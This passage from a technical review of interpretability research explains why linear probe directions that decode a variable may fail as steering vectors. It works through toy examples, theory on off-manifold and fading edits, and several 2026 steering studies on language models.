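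Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering in their 2024 experiments. For each property, they took the difference between the predicted activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector. They could flip the network's answer about either property without changing its answer about the other, unless the edits were extremely large. The hard property needed much smaller edits than the easy one because its two values lie closer together. A low reverse R² is therefore no reason to expect steering to fail.

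The variance share partly reflects training history. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap between the two properties narrowed. Making a property rarer in the training data also reduced its share, even though the network still output it with perfect accuracy.

A direction's influence depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this in four language models by differentiating the output with respect to an intermediate activation. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. Reverse predictivity doesn't involve later layers, so it can't detect this sensitivity.

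Rare and superposed features also score low. In the taxi network, if the taxi visited all 4,516 intersections equally often and the directions representing them were equally long, a single intersection would account for about 0.02% of the variance due to position. But the network uses that direction whenever the taxi is at that intersection. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that transfer tests, or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that decomposes activations into many rarely active features), would detect such features better.

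They used only vision models as pretrained networks, but propose applying the tests to language models and to published probes, such as those for the Othello board and for space and time. Doing so requires a complete list of the variables of interest, which is straightforward to make for a board but much harder for ordinary text.

They also predict that if a representation fails the tests, its directions will steer well on familiar inputs but less well on new combinations of variables or under changed conditions. They didn't test this. In the closest later work, Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions the output is sensitive to, which improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by 3%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best direction for probing was not the best for steering in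 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Neither study measured reverse predictivity or compared steering on familiar and new combinations of variables. The simulation would allow a simple first test, because the variables are equally decodable from its two kinds of trained network, but the networks' reverse R² values differ (0.78 and 0.99).

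## What does an edit along the probe direction do to the state?

Steering along a probe's weight vector can fail even if the probe decodes its variable perfectly. Adding the vector may change other variables, and the right edit may differ from one input to the next. The edited activation may be one that no input produces, and later computation may not use the edit or may undo it.

### Reading and writing directions

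Suppose an activation has two entries,

h1 = z + n, h2 = n,

where z is the variable we want to read and n is an unrelated variable. They are independent, and each has a variance of 1. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) computes h1 − h2 = z, so it reads z without error. But if z rises by 1 while n stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0). The reading direction and the writing direction are 45 degrees apart.

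Many different edits raise the probe's output by 1. The shortest is w/‖w‖² = (0.5, −0.5), which is what steering along w amounts to. It lowers h2 by 0.5, and h2 is n. The edited activation is therefore the one that belongs to a world where z is 1 higher and n is 0.5 lower. The probe can't detect the change in n, because its second weight is there to cancel n. What the edit does to the output depends on which combination of the entries the later layers use:

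| Later layers use | Effect of a real rise of 1 in z | Effect of the shortest probe edit |
|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h1 + h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | −0.5 |

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example for brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, so anyone who takes a large weight as a sign of the signal will wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it. In the paper's second example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier then gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, so an edit along those weights would point 63 degrees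 away from the difference between the classes.

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula that turns a probe's weights into what they call an activation pattern. For one probe with output ŷ = w·h + b, the pattern is

a = Σ_h w / (wᵀΣ_h w) = Cov(h, ŷ) / Var(ŷ),

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations. For several probes at once, with their weights in the columns of W, it is A = Σ_h W Σ_ŷ⁻¹. The derivation takes one line. Write the centred activation as h = aŷ + ε and require ε to be uncorrelated with ŷ. Multiplying by ŷ and averaging gives Cov(h, ŷ) = a·Var(ŷ). This is a regression of the activations on the probe's output, much like the one behind reverse predictivity.

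In the example, Σ_h has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σ_h w = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The variance of ŷ is 1, so the formula gives exactly the writing direction. The pattern has the same direction as w only if w is an eigenvector of Σ_h, for instance when the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

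The formula also connects the two standard steering vectors. For a least-squares probe, replacing ŷ in the covariance with the true variable y doesn't change the direction. If y is 0 or 1, and p is the share of ones, the covariance with y is p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means. So the mean difference points in the same direction as the least-squares probe's activation pattern.

A ridge penalty turns the probe's weights the same way. With penalty λ and N training examples, the weights in the two-entry example are proportional to (1 + λ/N, −1). At λ/N = 9 they point along (10, −1), only 6 degrees from the writing direction, but the probe's R² falls from 1 to 0.17. This may partly explain why Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe steered better than their least-squares probe, even though it was less accurate.

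Patterns and mean differences can also give the wrong steering direction, because both depend on correlations in the data. Suppose h1 = z and h2 = u, where u is a second variable that has a correlation of 0.8 with z. The probe (1, 0) is already the writing direction, but the pattern formula changes it to (1, 0.8) because u tends to be high when z is high. Steering along that vector would raise u as well. Probing both variables together solves the problem, because W and A = Σ_h Σ_h⁻¹ are then both the identity matrix. But this corrects only for variables that the researcher included. Comparing inputs that differ only in z is safer, where such inputs exist.

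Probe accuracy doesn't determine which vector to use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that, in a language model that answered medical questions, probe weights and mean differences had quite different geometry but classified almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%).

### When the right edit depends on the state

Sometimes no single vector makes the right edit for every input. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, the probe h1 + h2 − 1 gives the product of two signs. The activation is (0, 0) when the product is −1. When the product is +1, the activation is (2, 0) if both signs are positive and (0, 2) if both are negative. To change the product from +1 to −1, we have to subtract (2, 0) in the first case and (0, 2) in the second.

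The class means are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so their difference is (1, 1). The probe's weights and the formula of Haufe and colleagues give the same direction. Subtracting (1, 1) from (2, 0) gives (1, −1). The probe's output is then −1, as intended, but a ReLU unit can't output a negative number. Adding (1, 1) to (0, 0) gives (1, 1), which no pair of signs produces either.

Going from −1 to +1 is harder still, because the activation (0, 0) doesn't determine the right edit. Making both signs positive requires (2, 0), and making both negative requires (0, 2). An edit along the probe direction gives (1, 1), halfway between them. Suppose one later unit computes ReLU(h1 − 1), which is 1 if both signs are positive and 0 otherwise, and another computes ReLU(h2 − 1), which does the same for two negative signs. At (1, 1), both units output 0, so neither detects a matching pair of signs, even though the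 probe's output indicates that the signs agree.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for steering failures. If the differences in activations between paired prompts with and without some behaviour point in roughly the same direction, their average approximates each of them well. If they don't, adding the same offset to every input produces a large error for most inputs. In the ReLU example, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two edits it replaces. With 100 equally long edits at right angles to each other, the similarity would fall to 0.1.

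The dial is a milder case. Moving the hand forward by 30 degrees changes (cos θ, sin θ) by an amount that depends on θ. These changes average to zero around the whole dial, so the mean difference provides no steering vector. But the edit is still simple, because multiplying the pair by a fixed rotation matrix moves the hand correctly from any position.

If the right edit depends on the state, no constant vector will work for every state, however its direction is chosen. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including probe weights, mean differences and the gradient of a probe's score, and none consistently improved the answers. The tests were small, though, and state-dependence is only one possible cause.

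### Leaving the set of natural activations

The activation (1, 1) isn't a natural activation, because no input to the two ReLU units produces it. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering a language model almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces at that layer. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every possible activation.

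More precisely, let v be the difference between the mean activations of two fixed sets of prompts, with at least two prompts in each. Add v at every position of some prompt. Then with probability 1, the steered activation differs from the natural activation of every other prompt, at every position. The same holds for a random v. One can choose v to force a match at a single position, but the activations at the next position will then almost surely differ. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

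- The MLPs use a real-analytic activation function, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU doesn't.
- The network's weights start from a random draw, for example from a Gaussian distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- Prompts are strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
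- For the mean-difference vector, at least one pair of prompts from the two sets must differ in length, and neither set may have a position where all its prompts contain the same token.

The proof resembles the one for random linear reservoirs. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability 0. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is positive, so it can't be zero everywhere. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that the distance is zero for at least one pair is also 0. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random weights to trained ones.

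Prompts for chat models usually violate the last assumption because they start with the same special token and end with the same template, so the proof as written doesn't cover them. The conclusion probably still holds for them, since a countable set of points leaves almost all of the space empty.

But the theorem covers only exact matches. A steered activation could match no natural activation and still be very close to one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction but has fractions as close to it as we like. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close natural activations come to steered ones, and what happens when a computer rounds the numbers. When they looked for the token whose activation was nearest to each steered activation, they mostly recovered the original prompt, so steering had moved the activations off the natural set without bringing them near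 those of a different prompt.

Being off this set doesn't by itself make an edit fail. The theorem would also apply to a random vector one billionth as long as a normal steering vector, and adding that would change almost nothing. What matters is how the later layers respond to the new activation. Here are two ways in which they might compute the product from the two ReLU units:

F(h) = h1 + h2 − 1,
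G(h) = 2·ReLU(h1 − 1) + 2·ReLU(h2 − 1) − 1.

F and G agree on the natural activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), so we can't predict from experiments on unedited inputs whether an edit will work. If we add (1, 1) to (0, 0) to change the product from −1 to +1, the edit works for F, which gives +1, but fails for G, which still gives −1.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, have a general term for the harmless case. If ψ is the later computation and X a set of activations, the behavioural null-space is the set of vectors v for which

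ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

If the edited activation differs from the correct activation by such a vector, both have the same effect on behaviour. In the example, the edited activation (1, 1) differs from the correct activation (2, 0) by (−1, 1). Adding that vector never changes F, but it can change G.

An edit can also activate parts of the network that real inputs never activate, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(−h2). Since h2 is never negative on real inputs, this unit always outputs 0 on them, and we would probably overlook it. But subtracting (1, 1) from (2, 0) gives (1, −1), and the unit then outputs 1. If it feeds into an unrelated output, that output changes too. The product could still change exactly as planned, so a test that checks only the product would miss the side effect. The hidden unit could also produce the expected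 answer itself, which would make the edit look like evidence for a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues found that all three methods they examined produced activations that depart from natural ones: mean-difference edits, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace whose contents can be swapped between inputs. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because whether a departure matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

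An edit can also produce a natural activation and still be wrong. If z and n in the first example can take any values, the edit (0.5, −0.5) always produces a natural activation, but one that belongs to a world with the wrong n.

### Edits that later computation ignores

Let F(h) now be any output of the network, such as the score of one token, as a function of the activation h. Its gradient g lists how fast F changes with each entry of h. For a small edit αv,

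F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α g·v,

while the probe's output changes by α w·v. The first change depends on g and the second on w, and nothing in the fitting of the probe involves g. When we steer along w itself, the output changes by about α g·w, which is zero if the two vectors are at right angles. This is why the edit had no effect in the row of the table where later layers use h1 + h2. There g is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1).

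For an edit of a given length, the effect is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the edit and the gradient g. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so if a probe's direction were unrelated to g, steering along it would have under 2% of the effect of an equally long edit along g.

The approximation holds only for small edits. Suppose F = tanh(5h) for a single number h, and h = 1. The gradient is about 0.0009, so the predicted change in F from lowering h by 2 is about −0.002. The actual change is about −2, because F goes from almost +1 to almost −1. A large edit can therefore have a large effect even where the gradient is tiny.

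A probe can point away from g when the network holds several copies of a variable. Suppose h1 is z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, h2 is z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the later layers use only h1. A good probe gives h2 100 times the weight of h1 because h2 is less noisy. The shortest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 then changes h2 by about 1 and h1 by about 0.01, so it has about 1% of the effect of a real change in z. An edit along the writing direction, (1, 1), works because it changes both copies.

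Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, give an account of effective and ineffective perturbations in recurrent networks. The activations r of N neurons follow

τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(Wr + input), with W = (1/N) Σ_p m⁽ᵖ⁾n⁽ᵖ⁾ᵀ,

where τ is the time constant of a neuron and the sum has only K terms, far fewer than N. Everything that the neurons pass to each other therefore goes through K numbers, κ_p = n⁽ᵖ⁾·r/N. The encoding weights n determine how much each neuron contributes to these numbers. The embedding weights m determine how strongly each neuron responds to them.

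Now perturb the activations by a vector δ that is at right angles to every n⁽ᵖ⁾. Then Wδ = 0, so the tanh term is the same with and without the perturbation. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves τ dδ/dt = −δ, and therefore

δ(t) = δ(0)·e^(−t/τ).

The perturbation dies away without ever changing the K numbers. Only a perturbation with a component in the K-dimensional space of the encoding weights can affect the computation.

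A probe can still find the variable outside that space. If a neuron has nonzero embedding weights but encoding weights of 0, its activation varies with κ, so a probe can use it, but changing that activation has no effect. Dinc and colleagues prove that, in general, the ineffective directions also carry information about κ, because the tanh maps a few underlying numbers nonlinearly into activity that spans many dimensions.

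They tested this on a flip-flop task, in which a network has to hold two bits in memory and update them when pulses arrive. They took a trained network of 100 neurons and added 100 redundant ones, which responded to the memory but had encoding weights of 0. Then they added random connections among all 200 neurons, with weights about twice as variable as those of the structured connections. Perturbing the original neurons changed the stored bits, but when they perturbed the redundant ones, the bits stayed the same and the network quickly returned to its earlier state, even though the two groups were densely connected.

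Dinc and colleagues had to add the redundant neurons by hand, because few, if any, neurons in the networks they trained on a three-bit version of the task responded to the memory without contributing to it. Encoding and embedding weights were strongly correlated, which makes sense if nothing in training favors keeping a copy that the network doesn't use. Larger networks that perform many tasks may well be different, since a variable can remain from one computation while the network performs another.

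### Edits that fade

Even an effective edit may not last. A contracting reservoir has the echo state property, so two runs with the same inputs converge wherever they start. A run with an edit and a run without it are just such a pair. If c = ‖A‖ is below 1 and the edit is δ, the gap between them after k steps is at most

c^k · ‖δ‖.

For c = 0.9, at most 12% of the edit remains after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. The bound applies in every direction, including the writing direction. The state reflects the world, and so can be read, because it depends only on the inputs. The same property erases edits, since they aren't inputs.

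Suppose we edit the two-unit reservoir that tracked the dial so that both units represent a different position of the hand. The next step overwrites the first unit and halves the edit to the second. After seven steps, less than 1% of the edit is left. A real change in the hand's position would last, because later observations would change with it.

Repeating the edit at every step keeps it from fading. The displacement then builds up to at most ‖δ‖/(1 − c), or ten times the length of a single edit for c = 0.9. Its direction may also change. In a linear reservoir, the displacement approaches (I − A)⁻¹δ, which generally points in a different direction from δ, so the vector that sets a variable once isn't the right one to add at every step.

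The bound fails when the network's outputs become part of its inputs. An edit that changes the output then changes the next input as well, so the input terms no longer cancel when we subtract one run from the other. Take a single unit with the update

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + 0.1·s.

If s is an outside input that is always +1, the unit settles at x = 1. After an edit that sets x to −1, x climbs back, reaching 0.76 after 20 steps. If s is instead the sign of x(k), the unit's output feeds back into it. The unit can still rest at 1, but setting x to −1 makes s −1 too, so x stays at −1. A smaller edit, from 1 to 0.1, leaves the sign unchanged and fades as before. With feedback, an edit can last if it is large enough to move the unit to another stable state.

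Maass, Joshi and Sontag (2007), in *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits*, proved how much feedback can add. Their theorem covers a large class of systems, including some whose memory fades. With a suitable feedback function and readout, neither of which has any memory of its own, such a system can reproduce the response of any system that obeys an equation of the form

d^n z/dt^n = G(z, dz/dt, …) + u(t),

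where u is the input and G is smooth. Many such systems never forget. The theorem assumes that there is no noise, but Maass and colleagues also show that a noisy circuit with feedback can reliably hold one of a finite number of states. *Persistent Memory in Single Node Delay-Coupled Reservoir Computing* confirmed in simulations that trained feedback can store memories for a practically unlimited time.

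Language models have feedback of this kind because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. A brief edit that changes a single word may therefore change all the text after it. Attention can also retrieve information from an edited position at full strength many tokens later, so the reservoir bound doesn't apply to transformers. Later layers can still undo an edit, which is why Li and colleagues repeated their edits to Othello-GPT at successive layers.

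### When a linear edit is exact

Let r stand for everything about the input other than z, and write the activation as h(z, r). We want a fixed vector v such that adding Δ·v always gives the activation that a rise of Δ in z would have produced. Such a vector exists exactly when

h(z, r) = z·v + q(r)

for some function q. In words, the activation has to be linear in z, and the other variables must not affect how it changes with z. If z is a yes-or-no variable, the condition is simply that h(1, r) − h(0, r) is the same for every r. With pairs of inputs that differ only in z, we can check this directly.

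The function q can be arbitrarily nonlinear and account for nearly all the variance, so a variable with a very low reverse R² can still be perfectly steerable. Linear edits work poorly when the rest of the activation also depends on z. For example, suppose the activation has the entries cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, and so on up to sin 10θ. If we change the first two entries to move the hand, the other 18 still encode its old position.

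An edit along the probe's weight vector is exact only if that vector is also parallel to v. If z is uncorrelated with q(r), the least-squares weights are proportional to Σ_h⁻¹v, so they are parallel to v only if v is an eigenvector of Σ_h. That holds when q(r) varies only at right angles to v. In the first example, n moves the activation along (1, 1), which isn't at right angles to (1, 0), so the probe edit changed n.

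The new value of z also has to be possible given the rest of the world. If the observer of the two coins is 95% sure that the dealer is using the biased one, adding 0.1 to that probability gives 1.05. The edit also has to reach every place where the network stores z. Even an exact edit at a transformer's last position is not enough if attention in a later layer reads the old value from an earlier position.

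If we care only about the output, the edited activation may differ from the correct one, as long as the later layers produce the same output from both. F above meets this weaker condition for the edit from (0, 0) to (1, 1), even though no vector satisfies the exact condition for those two ReLU units.

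## What happens when researchers steer along decodable directions?

Steering experiments from 2026 gave very mixed results. One vector switched a model's answers from English to Chinese almost completely, while others had no measurable effect even though probes could decode the target variable nearly perfectly. We can learn something about the network from some of these failures, but others may have happened only because the edit was too small.

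### Language and Atari games

Steering has worked most clearly for language. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each layer, Srivastav computed the principal components of activations from 20,000 sentence pairs in two languages and picked the component that best separated the languages. The steering vector was that component, scaled so that a strength of 1 equals the average gap between the languages.

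Steering at layer 18 of Qwen with a strength of 5 raised the share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts from 0% to 99.4%. Random vectors of the same length raised it to 2.7%. Steering in the other direction cut the share from 89% to 0.1%, while random vectors cut it to 86.6%.

The success of steering depended heavily on the layer. Steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and was very difficult at layer 12, so someone who tested only layer 12 might have concluded that language can't be steered. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at 17 to 21. At the last layer, strong edits made the text repetitive.

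Removing the component from the activations gave further evidence that Qwen uses it. Removal had no effect at early and middle layers, but at the last layer it cut the Chinese share from 89% to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English.

Because the steering vector is a principal component, this method avoids the mismatch between a probe's weights and its activation pattern. Language also affects nearly every word of the output, so the network almost certainly uses information about it. But a count of Chinese characters doesn't measure whether the answer still makes sense. In one example, steering towards Spanish on a prompt about a diabetes researcher produced a reply that asked what the user's question was about.

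*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. The edits moved activations either way along this direction by up to 25% of the average activation's length. Qwen2-7B's score changed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes, while control directions, either random or at right angles to the learned one, had no significant effect. In all six models tested, the learned direction changed the score by at least 4 points more than the controls did.

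The evidence from Atari games is weaker. Zhang probed IRIS and DIAMOND but reports steering results only for one layer of IRIS, in Breakout. Adding the probe directions for the ball and the paddle changed the network's predictions, and the change grew with the strength of the edit (correlation of about 0.97). Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses these directions.

But almost any direction would give that correlation. Zhang measured the change as a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small edits, it grows with the square of the edit's length, as Shafran and Geva confirmed for random directions in language models. Evenly spaced strengths starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. Zhang didn't test random directions, and a KL divergence can't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The result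 does show that sensitivity varies between directions, since edits of the same length changed the predictions about 16 times as much for the paddle as for the ball.

### Pythia: were the edits large enough?

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested when steering starts to work during training. The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from many stages of training. They covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages, with four kinds of task. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 onwards at every size. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, at one layer and measured how far the correct answer's score moved relative to that of its strongest competitor.

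In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect was no larger than expected from random directions of the same length. Of the other five, four were significantly negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive. Chance alone would produce about two such results. Xun concludes that variables become readable long before they become steerable, and that this gap persists in larger models.

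The edits had very little effect. No average change in the score exceeded 0.016 logits (the units of a token's score before the softmax). Random edits typically changed it by 0.004 to 0.033 logits, depending on the model's size. If two answers are equally likely, a change of 0.033 logits moves the probability of one from 50% to 50.8%.

Whether an edit of length 1 is small depends on the size of the activations. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the activation's typical component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. At step 1,000, the edit was therefore about 26 times the typical component, but the model could hardly do the tasks yet (its own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.524). By the end of training, the AUROC had risen to 0.909, but the edit was less than half the typical component.

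If the two values of the variable lie at +2.16 and −2.16 at the end of training, changing one into the other takes an edit of length 4.32. If effects grow in proportion to length, this edit would shift the score by about 0.01 logits, while a random edit of the same length would shift it by about 0.14. This suggests that the probe direction is weak, at least for small edits. But effects may not grow in proportion, because a network may respond only once the edit crosses a threshold. Xun reports that larger strengths had no effect either but doesn't give their values, so it's unclear whether any edit was long enough to flip the variable.

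Xun also argues that the network becomes less sensitive to the variable, because the edit's effect stays below 0.11% of the typical component as that component grows. But the edit's length is fixed, so this ratio would shrink as the component grows even if the network's sensitivity stayed the same.

### Paper losses and realized losses

People take different risks after a loss that is still open (a "paper" loss) than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They took the mean difference between activations for 756 matched pairs of prompts, and the resulting direction at layer 18 also separated new prompts. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

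At every strength from −50 to +150, the median change in the wager was zero. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, including by 12 francs at −50, where a working vector should have lowered it. Prompts with a larger difference along the direction didn't produce larger differences in wagers (r = 0.07).

As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper. Steering moved the share of "realized" answers in the intended direction, but only from 14.0% to 19.8% at +100 and to 12.0% at −100. Without steering, the model was right just 52% of the time. So the distinction was clear in the activations but hardly affected the model's answers, even when the question was about it. Some of the prompts contained the instructions twice, which may have confused the model.

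The edits may also have been small. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker measured a within-class variance of 4,000 to 7,000 per dimension. With 3,840 dimensions, a typical activation is therefore about 4,000 to 5,000 away from its class mean. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the variance is about 0.01, that distance is about 6. If Gemma 3 4B has a similar spread to Gemma-3-12B, a vector of length 150 is a small edit, although it would be a very large one in LLaMA.

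### Medical errors

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports steering failures that can't be explained by the edits being too small. The study used medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind. Another probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

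The study tested 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, including steering along mean differences or probe weights, at several layers at once, and in subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy. A typical edit had about 17% of the residual stream's length, and edits still changed 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions examined more closely. On another task, the same code successfully made the model refuse more borderline requests.

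When the study removed each activation's component along the mean difference, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points (p = 0.01), while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. This counts against the view that the probe found only a correlate, because erasing a direction the network ignored should not lower accuracy. Either correct reasoning depends on the direction itself, or the direction overlaps with others that the model needs for its reasoning.

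The erasure result has some weaknesses. A second version that adjusted for variation within each class lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which wasn't significant. The method is called LEACE in the abstract, the name of an established technique for erasing concepts, but according to a footnote, the study didn't test the full technique. As written, the formula sets the component to zero instead of its average value, so the erasure may also shift every activation by a constant amount. Srivastav's ablation avoided this by subtracting the mean first.

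Another result suggests why steering didn't help. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe for these errors reached only 54.4%, where chance was 50%. So the signal appears mostly while the model writes its answer. It may be partly a consequence of the mistake, and pushing the activations away from "mistaken" doesn't supply the missing reasoning.

A small neural network trained to compute a different edit for each activation did better. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025), correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. Its edits were about as long as the linear ones, and it learned from the same labels. This is some evidence that the right edit depends on the state, but the gain is modest and comes from one experiment.

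### One variable, several directions

When one steering vector fails, another direction for the same variable may still work. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, such as a developer's system prompt that required JSON and a user message that asked for plain text. The model usually obeyed the user. Probes on the last token of the prompt could predict whom it would obey with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.97, compared with 0.80 for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style.

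Three ways of fitting a probe gave nearly unrelated directions. The mean difference had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with a discriminant that corrects for the variation within each class, and 0.07 with logistic regression. For steering, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four kinds of conflict and discarded broken or repetitive text before scoring:

| Vector added at layer 12 | Share of answers that obey the system prompt |
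|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Discriminant, with the strongest linear separation | 0.156 |
| Logistic probe for one kind of conflict (strength 5) | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four logistic probes (strength 5) | 0.395 |
| Average of the four logistic probes (strength 7) | 0.530 |

The direction that best separated the outcomes had almost no effect, while an average of four individually weak vectors quadrupled obedience. One possible reason is that each probe combines a direction common to all conflicts with details of its own conflict, and averaging cancels some of those details.

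The improvement didn't extend to two of the eight combinations of conflict and role, which stayed near zero. The checker also sometimes counted the future tense as the present tense, which inflates the score. The experiment covers only one model and four conflicts about format and style, and it didn't test the mean difference as a steering vector.

Sadeghi and Becker did test it, in a comparison that also controls for the strength of the edit. They used a family of directions

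w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ_W the covariance within each class. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a small λ gives a discriminant much like the one that failed on the instruction conflicts. They scaled every edit so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This prevents a direction from winning merely because it disrupts the model more.

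For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction in all three models was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For sentiment, a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference itself, although this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

But mean differences don't always beat trained probes. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* compared them in 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts. A success had to show the concept and still answer the prompt coherently. Averaged over all strengths, the success rates were:

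| Model | Mean difference | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

In Qwen and Gemma, the probe vectors needed about 20 times the strength for comparable effects. Some of this gap may only reflect the vectors' lengths, which the study didn't equalise. Either way, a comparison at one fixed strength would have made the probes look ineffective.

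### Function vectors: steerable but not decodable?

Conversely, steering can work even when the information seems unreadable. A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed such vectors by subtracting the average activation for prompts without worked examples from the average for prompts with them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in each of six models, for 72 combinations.

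Nadaf defined "decodable" using the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. An answer counted as decodable if its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. By this test, 10 of the 72 combinations were steerable but not decodable, and only three were decodable but not steerable. In the most extreme case, steering made Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time.

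Half of the ten cases disappeared when Nadaf replaced the logit lens with a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. In those cases, the activation contained the answer, but in a form that the unembedding couldn't decode.

The other five are not strong evidence that the answer was absent. Three involve the colours of objects. In those three, the nonlinear probe ranked the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but so did a control probe trained on shuffled labels, because there are so few colours to choose from. Such a test can't show whether the colour is encoded. Each task also had only 60 to 95 word pairs, and the probe was tested on words it hadn't seen in training.

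The comparison has a more basic problem. The function vector probably encodes which task to do, but the experiment used the logit lens to look for the task's answer, in activations without steering. In the 88% case, the best reading came from the last layer, where the logit lens simply gives the model's own prediction, so the unsteered model was not about to produce the expected token. The reading hardly improved after steering (at most 7.8%), even though the model then produced the right capital within five tokens. Perhaps the model wrote something else before the capital's name, or the name began with a different token from the expected one.

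Function vectors show that a steering vector need not resemble the output it causes. Even when steering was over 90% accurate, the unembedding turned the vectors into meaningless lists of tokens. The vectors worked best at early layers, where many layers remained to turn them into an answer.

### Comparing the explanations

The possible causes of failure call for different experiments:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Evidence so far |
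|---|---|---|
| The edit is too small | Scale it by the natural gap between the variable's values | Open for Pythia and Gemma; unlikely for medical errors |
| The layer is wrong | Repeat the edit at every layer | Chinese: resistance at layer 12, success at 17 to 23 |
| The direction is wrong | Compare directions for one variable at equal side effects | Instruction conflicts: 0.156 against 0.530 |
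| Other computations share the direction | Erase it, and compare with random erasures | Medical errors: −3.6 points against +0.3 |
| The right edit depends on the state | Train a nonlinear edit on the same labels | Medical errors: +2.8 points against about 0 |
| The network doesn't use the variable | Change it in the input and see whether the output changes | Gemma: 52% accuracy when asked directly |

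A null result from one vector at one layer and one strength is consistent with almost every row of the table. The Pythia experiments are close to this case, since they tested one vector at one layer over an unspecified range of strengths. The medical experiments rule out more, because they varied the strength, layer and direction and included a task where steering worked. The erasure result makes it less likely that the network ignores the direction, but it can't distinguish a shared direction from one that correct reasoning needs.

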